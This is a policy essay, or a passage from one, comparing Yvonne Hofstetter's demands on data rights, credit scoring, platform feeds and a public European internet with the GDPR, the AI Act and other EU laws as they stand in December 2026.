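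In her 2016 book, Hofstetter used historical examples to support the idea of the oath. She wrote that technologists are always the first who can know how great a risk their system poses to society. She recalled that physicists of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, helped draft the American atomic energy law of 1946, and that one of them, Leó Szilárd, had petitioned President Truman in July 1945 not to use the bomb. The law put atomic energy under civilian control, but the United States dropped the bomb three weeks after the petition. Even if an oath leads engineers to speak up, someone with power still has to act on their warning.

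The joint programme, unlike Hofstetter's own, contains no right to payment for data. It also relies on decentralised systems, including a network of sensors run by citizens, whereas hers relies more on the state.

Similar ideas had reached the German government by then. In December 2015, justice minister Heiko Maas published 13 digital rights in the newspaper *Die Zeit*, according to a summary by Deutsche Telekom. One was a right to an analogue world, meaning that nobody should face discrimination for not using digital services. This is very close to the negative freedom Hofstetter had demanded a year earlier, though Maas did not necessarily get the idea from her. According to the journalist Augstein (2017) in *Reclaim Autonomy*, Maas also wanted an "Algorithmen-TÜV", an inspection of algorithms named after the German bodies that inspect cars. Such an inspection would give officials a definite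 task, which the manifesto's trustees lacked. Maas's list is separate from the Charter of Digital Fundamental Rights of the European Union, which a group of politicians, writers and academics presented in late 2016.

### Lawsuits, fees and a second internet

*Das Ende der Demokratie* is mostly diagnosis and fiction. Hofstetter gave fewer than 50 of its 512 pages to solutions, with one chapter on infrastructure that protects fundamental rights and another on "digitales Umgebungsrecht", or digital environment law. The name recalls ambient intelligence, the researchers' term for surroundings that anticipate the needs of the people in them, and suggests rules that apply to those surroundings as a whole. Elsewhere in the book, Hofstetter warned against developers who fail to build rules that serve society into their AI.

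Rabe picked out three proposals: a wider right to sue over machines, an end to the free-of-charge economy, and a second, public internet in Europe. He conceded that they sound mad in such a short summary, but found that they no longer did by the end of the book.

Rabe's German phrase for the first is a right to sue "against machines". A machine owns nothing and cannot pay damages, so people would have to sue whoever built or used it, unless the law made machines legal persons. Hofstetter's motive is clearer than how such a suit would work. She opened the book with a passage in which the philosopher Hannah Arendt calls bureaucracy the most tyrannical form of rule because it is rule by nobody, leaving no one to answer for what is going on. Below it she placed a remark by Gideon Shimshon that platforms have now replaced bureaucracy.

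A lawsuit would force somebody to answer. But a person refused a loan because of a score would have to show that the score was wrong and that it caused the refusal, and the lender holds the evidence for both. The right to sue would be of little use unless courts could order the lender to disclose how it reached the score or to prove that the score was sound.

To end the free-of-charge economy, a government would have to ban or tax services that make money from personal data, or persuade people to pay for services they now get free. Persuasion would probably fail as long as free rivals were easily available. A ban would work better, but it would shut out people who cannot afford the fees, and Hofstetter had complained that those who stay out of digital life are already disadvantaged. The proposal therefore needs either a free basic service or a subsidy for poorer users.

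The second internet raises the question of funding again, on a larger scale. It is also unclear what she meant by "internet". The surveillance she described happens mostly in apps and on websites, so new cables would change little unless Europe also built search, mail and social networks to run on them. Those services would also have to win users from Facebook, which StudiVZ had failed to do.

A state that ran such a network would also hold the data, even though the right to informational self-determination began as a protection against the state. Germany has dealt with a similar problem in broadcasting. Households pay a compulsory fee to fund the public broadcasters, which are supervised by councils that include members from churches, unions, parties and other groups. This keeps any government from directly controlling the news. A public internet could use a similar arrangement, although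 the broadcasters' councils have never had to protect private messages.

Frank Schirrmacher, the late co-publisher of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, had also suggested that Europe build its own networks. Augstein compared the idea to the moon landing and said it would be cheaper and simpler to make American firms obey European law, for instance by fining them two per cent of their worldwide turnover. Petri gave the same answer three years later, and there is no good response to this objection to Hofstetter's public internet unless the fines fail.

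### Why Brussels

Hofstetter dedicated the book to the European Parliament, and Rabe found her trust in European politics almost touching. He linked that trust to the Apple tax case. In August 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple, although both the company and the Irish government objected. For someone who feared that private firms were outgrowing the state, the order was a rare sign that a public authority could still impose its will on one of the largest.

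Her experience in Germany was another reason to look to the EU for regulation. She had told the Bavarian parliament that she met little interest among the Christian Democratic parties, and that Chancellor Merkel wanted doubters to stand aside so that Germany would not miss out on Big Data as it had on genetic engineering. The EU market is also too valuable for any large platform to leave, unlike the market of a single member state.

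There were still reasons to question her trust. The Apple order came from the Commission, which has enforcement powers that the Parliament lacks, and the high-frequency traders also lobbied in Brussels. The EU's highest court upheld the order in September 2024, which supports her view, but this came eight years after the Commission issued it, long enough for a platform to change its product many times.

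### Newsfeeds and weapons

In 2017 Hofstetter contributed an essay on social media to Augstein's collection, which grew out of a conference held in Schirrmacher's memory the previous autumn. She argued in the essay's title that anyone who reads newsfeeds on advertising platforms can expect propaganda, but not the truth. The state can ask a social network to check its stories if the network is a kind of newspaper. But if it is a business that sells attention to advertisers, checking single posts doesn't remove its incentive to favour whatever holds people's attention, and her call to end the free-of-charge economy is the more fitting remedy.

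But advertising cannot be the whole explanation, because newspapers relied largely on it for more than a century and many still reported accurately. A newspaper has an editor who is legally responsible for what it prints, and it shows all its readers the same page, so rivals and critics can see it too. A personalised feed has neither check. The case for transparency and user-chosen filters is therefore stronger than the case against advertising itself.

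Hofstetter was known mainly for her work on civilian questions when she received the Theodor Heuss Award in 2018. War became prominent in her work only from 2019, but she had already said in 2014 that Google's purchases contained the parts for intelligent weapon control and autonomous drones. She cited this as a reason for alarm about Google's power, and did not call for a ban on such weapons or propose rules for armies.

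Her defence work therefore does not reverse the demands she made in that lecture. It also fits her call for European autonomy, since 21strategies develops the kind of AI she thought Europe was losing, and does so in Germany. Her seat on NATO's review board gives her a part in making rules, as the board began work in February 2023 on a certification standard meant to keep the alliance's AI projects in line with international law.

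Hofstetter set a harder test in 2016, when she wrote that AI must remain humane and open to democratic control. An officer who has seconds to accept or reject a tactical recommendation is in a weaker position than the traders whose reliance on machines had frightened her, and the officer's approval may mean very little. The remedies she had endorsed for civilian systems, such as outside trustees for the algorithms and a complaints procedure for those affected, are hard to apply to software that an army has to keep secret from its enemies.

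## How do her demands compare with the GDPR and later European law?

Hofstetter supported the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Europe's main data protection law, but she did not originate it. The European Commission proposed it in January 2012, seventeen months before her newspaper essay on data and more than two years before her first book. By the time she spoke in the Bavarian parliament in November 2014, the European Parliament had voted for its own version and the member states were still negotiating theirs.

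The moderator, Ursula Münch, asked her that evening whether the draft law could bring the problems in her lecture under control. Hofstetter did not quite answer, but she backed the draft, both because it would relieve firms of 28 national laws and because Germany's rules went back to the 1970s and left out things it covered. She called it a directive, as Münch had just done, but it was a regulation, which applies directly in every member state. A directive has to be written into each country's own statutes. Hofstetter wanted a single standard, so she probably just used the wrong word.

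The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. Comments by Hofstetter on the finished law or on the AI Act of 2024 are hard to find, though she may well have made some in a talk or interview. Any comparison therefore has to start from her demands between 2013 and 2017.

### Did she influence these laws?

The dates largely rule out Hofstetter's influence on the GDPR's basic design. In the same discussion, Sabine Leutheusser-Schnarrenberger said the draft was meant to include data protection by design and by default, sanctions, and a rule that any company serving people in Europe must follow European law wherever it has its headquarters. The rule on automated decisions is older still. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already restricted decisions that a machine alone makes about a person, and named creditworthiness as an example.

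Hofstetter could have influenced later laws through her advisory posts. GESDA lists her as a member of Deutsche Telekom's data protection advisory board and of a commission on democracy and technology at Chatham House, a London think tank. According to Thomas Petri, Telekom said in 2014 that it was the only telecoms group arguing in Europe for a high standard of data protection. These posts gave her access to people who talk to lawmakers, but neither body writes laws.

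Other people's influence on the AI Act is better documented than Hofstetter's. The European Commission's 2020 white paper on AI cited a scheme of risk levels from Germany's Data Ethics Commission, of which she was not a member. No known document attributes any clause of these laws to her.

### Demands and laws side by side

| Demand | Who made it | Closest European law | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
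| Disclosure of data, purposes, buyers and conclusions | Hofstetter, 2017 | GDPR, Articles 13–15 | Mostly law |
| Control over data, including deletion | Hofstetter, 2014 | GDPR, Article 17 | Law, with exceptions |
| Automatic copy of one's data in a mailbox | Digital Manifesto's companion text | GDPR, Articles 15 and 20 | Only on request |
| Protection built into devices | Hofstetter, 2014 | GDPR, Article 25; Cyber Resilience Act | Partly law |
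| Filters that users control | Digital Manifesto, 2015 | Digital Services Act, Articles 27 and 38 | One alternative on the largest platforms |
| Limits on big nudging and citizen scores | Digital Manifesto, 2015 | AI Act, Article 5 | Narrow bans |
| Wider right to sue over machines | Hofstetter, 2016 | GDPR, Article 82; Product Liability Directive | Partly law |
| Payment for data | Hofstetter, 2014 | None | Not enacted |
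| Staying offline without penalty | Hofstetter, 2014 | No general rule | Not enacted |
| Public European internet | Hofstetter, 2016 | None | Not enacted |

### What people can find out and have erased

Article 15 of the GDPR comes close to her 2017 demand. If a person asks, a company must tell them why it uses their data, how long it expects to keep the data, where it got the data and who receives them. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the company must normally name the actual recipients, so "marketing partners" is not enough. The article does not mention conclusions drawn from the data, but the court had held in 2017 that personal data include opinions and assessments about a person, and a credit score is an assessment of a person.

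For the same reason, Article 17 on erasure covers inferred data. A company must erase a conclusion about an identifiable person if it no longer needs the conclusion, if it reached the conclusion unlawfully, or if the person withdraws consent and no other legal ground remains. But erasing a source record does not automatically erase what the company inferred from it. The Bavarian police in Hofstetter's example had gone further. The article does not cover a general pattern, such as a finding that people who telephone at night repay less reliably, because the pattern is not about an identifiable person.

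One of the court's rulings of December 2023 resembles the police case. When a German court releases someone from their remaining debts, the public insolvency register shows this for six months. The credit bureau Schufa had copied these entries and kept them for three years. Under the ruling, Schufa could not keep them longer than the register did, and the people affected could demand erasure. The ruling did not settle what should happen to scores that Schufa had already calculated from those entries.

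The GDPR is harder to apply to learning systems. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, said in December 2024 that an authority may order a company to erase an AI model developed with unlawfully processed data. Authorities will probably use this severe penalty rarely.

Article 20 of the GDPR lets people take their data to another provider in a machine-readable format. It covers data they supplied, which regulators read as including data a device recorded about them, but not what the company inferred from it. A customer who leaves a fitness app can take her pulse readings, for example, but not the app's estimate of her health.

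Article 25 of the GDPR requires companies to build in data protection and to set it as the default. This matches Hofstetter's design principle but leaves out a case she cared about. The duty falls on whoever decides how to use the data, so it does not cover a firm that makes a heating sensor that leaks data but never handles the readings itself. The Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 will bind manufacturers of connected devices directly and require that the devices process only the data they need, but most of it applies only from December 2027.

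Hansen and Polenz (2018) argue in *Die DSGVO* that the GDPR also widened the powers of private firms to collect and process data, and gave consumers new rights and means of enforcement in return. Hofstetter's 2014 endorsement did not mention these wider powers.

Fines under Article 83 of the GDPR can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Petri had wanted powers like those of the competition authorities, which can fine companies up to 10 per cent of turnover. Very large fines are no longer just a threat, as the Irish authority fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023. But Max Schrems saw a weakness in enforcement, because a fine requires an authority that is willing and able to pursue the case.

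### The loan that nobody refused

Hofstetter asked whom an ordinary person could call when a bank turned them down. The GDPR addresses this in Article 22, which gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Regulators and the court treat this as a ban, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

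Despite the ban, a company may automate a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if national or European law permits it, or if the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person reach a human, give their view and contest the decision. Profiling that does not lead to a decision covered by the ban remains legal if it meets the GDPR's other conditions.

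This left an obvious loophole for credit scoring. The bureau could say it only calculated a number, and the bank could say an employee made the decision. In the Schufa case, a bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score. She asked Schufa how it had calculated the score. Schufa described its method in general terms, withheld the weightings as a trade secret and said the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The court reasoned that otherwise only the bank would have to explain the score, even though the bureau was the one that understood it.

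The ruling did not outlaw scoring, but disputes now depend on how heavily a particular lender relies on the score, which a rejected applicant can hardly know. The court also seriously doubted that the German provision on scoring was a valid exception, and sent that question back to the court in Wiesbaden.

The February 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria further clarified what applicants may learn about automated credit checks. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of such a check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used on her data, and that giving her the formula would not be enough. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be acceptable. If the credit bureau claims a trade secret, it must show the material to an authority or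 court, which then weighs the bureau's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

If a lender did count presses of the delete key, this ruling might require it to tell a rejected applicant that she would have passed with half as many corrections. Once she knew about the criterion, she could attack it as absurd.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, addresses Hofstetter's Facebook examples more directly. It bars lenders from using social networks as an outside source when they assess whether a consumer can repay. This removes one kind of data from the decision altogether, which neither payment nor consent could do.

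### Feeds, nudges and scores

The Digital Services Act of 2022 requires online platforms to explain their main criteria for recommending content. Platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one recommendation option that does not rely on profiling, typically a chronological feed on social networks. This meets a small part of the demand in the Digital Manifesto, which called for users to choose and adjust the filter themselves.

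It also leaves the profiled version as the default. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users keep their choice of a feed without profiling, because Facebook and Instagram kept switching them back. The choice was lost whenever someone closed the app, so it protected only users who kept selecting it again.

The act bans platforms from targeting advertisements using profiles based on sensitive data, such as health, religion or political opinions, and from showing minors any advertising based on profiling. Platforms can still use adults' other data to choose which advertisements they see. Hofstetter objected to the business model as a whole, which remains lawful.

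The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people in ways that seriously impair their ability to decide and that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The ban would not cover much of what the manifesto called big nudging. For example, a government app that used personal data to coax people into taking the stairs would be manipulative in the manifesto's sense, but it would be unlikely to cause significant harm.

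The ban on social scoring is closer to what they wanted. No public authority or company may use AI to rate people over time by their social behaviour or personality and then treat them badly in an unrelated context or out of proportion to what they did. Ordinary credit scoring from payment records remains legal.

### Human oversight, and an exception for armies

AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness, or assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance, count as high-risk under the AI Act. Their makers will have to manage risks, check data quality, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. Car insurance is not on the high-risk list, so these duties do not apply to the telematics boxes Hofstetter warned about.

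The AI Act addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's recommendations, which Hofstetter had seen among traders. Overseers must be able to stay aware of this tendency and to override the system. Whether a busy clerk will do so depends more on her employer than on the software.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from whoever uses a high-risk system to make a decision that seriously affects them. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can also apply when a human makes the decision with the system's help.

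None of this covers AI built solely for military use. The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) notes this exemption and adds that Parliament has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. Hofstetter now works in military AI, and the exemption would cover purely military products of her firm, 21strategies.

### Suing over a machine

In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to use the right to sue that Hofstetter calls for. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases could have presumed that a company's fault had caused the harmful output. Member states and Parliament never agreed on the proposal. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop it and later withdrew it.

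The new Product Liability Directive is still in place and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. Courts can order disclosure here too. But the directive provides compensation only for death, physical or medically recognised psychological injury, damage to property, and loss of private data. It therefore covers an injury caused by a robot mower but not a wrongly refused loan. The loan applicant has to rely on Article 82 of the GDPR, which grants compensation for breaches of data protection law, and must prove the damage she suffered.

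### Payment, a public internet and staying offline

No European law requires companies to pay people for their data, so Hofstetter's proposed micropayments have no legal basis. A 2019 directive gives consumers remedies when a digital service they receive in exchange for personal data is faulty, but it also states that personal data are not a commodity. This position follows the principled objection to data ownership.

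There is no public European internet either. The nearest thing is the digital identity wallet, an app that member states must provide so people can prove their identity online, but it is a single tool used on other people's networks.

In line with Hofstetter's demands, nobody may be put at a disadvantage in public services, private services or the labour market for not using the wallet. But this protects only people who refuse one app, and the EU has no such rule for people who refuse digital services in general. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice accepted that users who decline tracking may have to pay an "appropriate fee" for an equivalent service. Hofstetter's negative freedom would rule out charging people extra for refusing, at least where the charge amounts to a penalty.

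### The position in December 2026

The AI Act's bans have applied since February 2025, its duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and most of its transparency rules, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, since August 2026. The duties for credit and insurance systems were also due to start in August 2026 but now start in December 2027. Those for AI inside regulated products start in August 2028. Article 86 depends on the high-risk classification, so it will do little for borrowers before December 2027.

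The delay comes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025. In May 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed to weaken some duties for industry and add a ban on AI applications that can produce sexualised deepfakes (Glismann and Köver, *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, 2026). The Council gave its final approval in June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

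Germany's cabinet approved a draft law in February 2026 that would make the Bundesnetzagentur, the regulator for telecoms and energy networks, the main authority for the AI Act. The financial regulator BaFin would supervise AI in the financial firms it already oversees. A rejected borrower could therefore have to deal with a data protection authority about the profile and with BaFin about the system that produced it.

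Supporters of the Omnibus argue that the rules cost too much. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029. There is evidence that the rules are a burden. Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel found that about a third of the apps in Google's store disappeared after the GDPR took effect, and that new launches fell by half. A count of apps does not show how many of them relied on data they did not need, but Markus Blume's worry about lost technology had some basis.

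Critics on the other side see deregulation as a retreat. Csernatoni (2025), at the Carnegie Endowment, warned that it could erode democratic oversight, and recommended that Europe build its own digital infrastructure and regulate AI that has both civilian and military uses. These recommendations are close to Hofstetter's combination of rules and European autonomy, but go further on weapons.

The Omnibus's changes to the GDPR are not yet law. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, make it easier to train AI on such data, and let companies automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. The last change would widen an exception in Article 22 that lenders use. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. They would keep the current definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*,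 but allow companies to train AI on personal data on the basis of "legitimate interest", with a right to object. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) reports that campaigners call this a blanket permission. Parliament expects to settle its position in February, and negotiations will follow.

The Commission had also proposed letting people accept or refuse tracking once, for instance in their browser, and requiring websites to respect the choice for at least six months. This was a modest version of the software agent Hofstetter imagined in 2014, and it would have spared people many of the separate permissions that the manifesto's mailbox would have required. The member states rejected it. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany and France led the opposition, warning of harm to the European economy. Germany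 still voted against the joint position, partly because it wanted websites to be able to ask again after three months instead of four.
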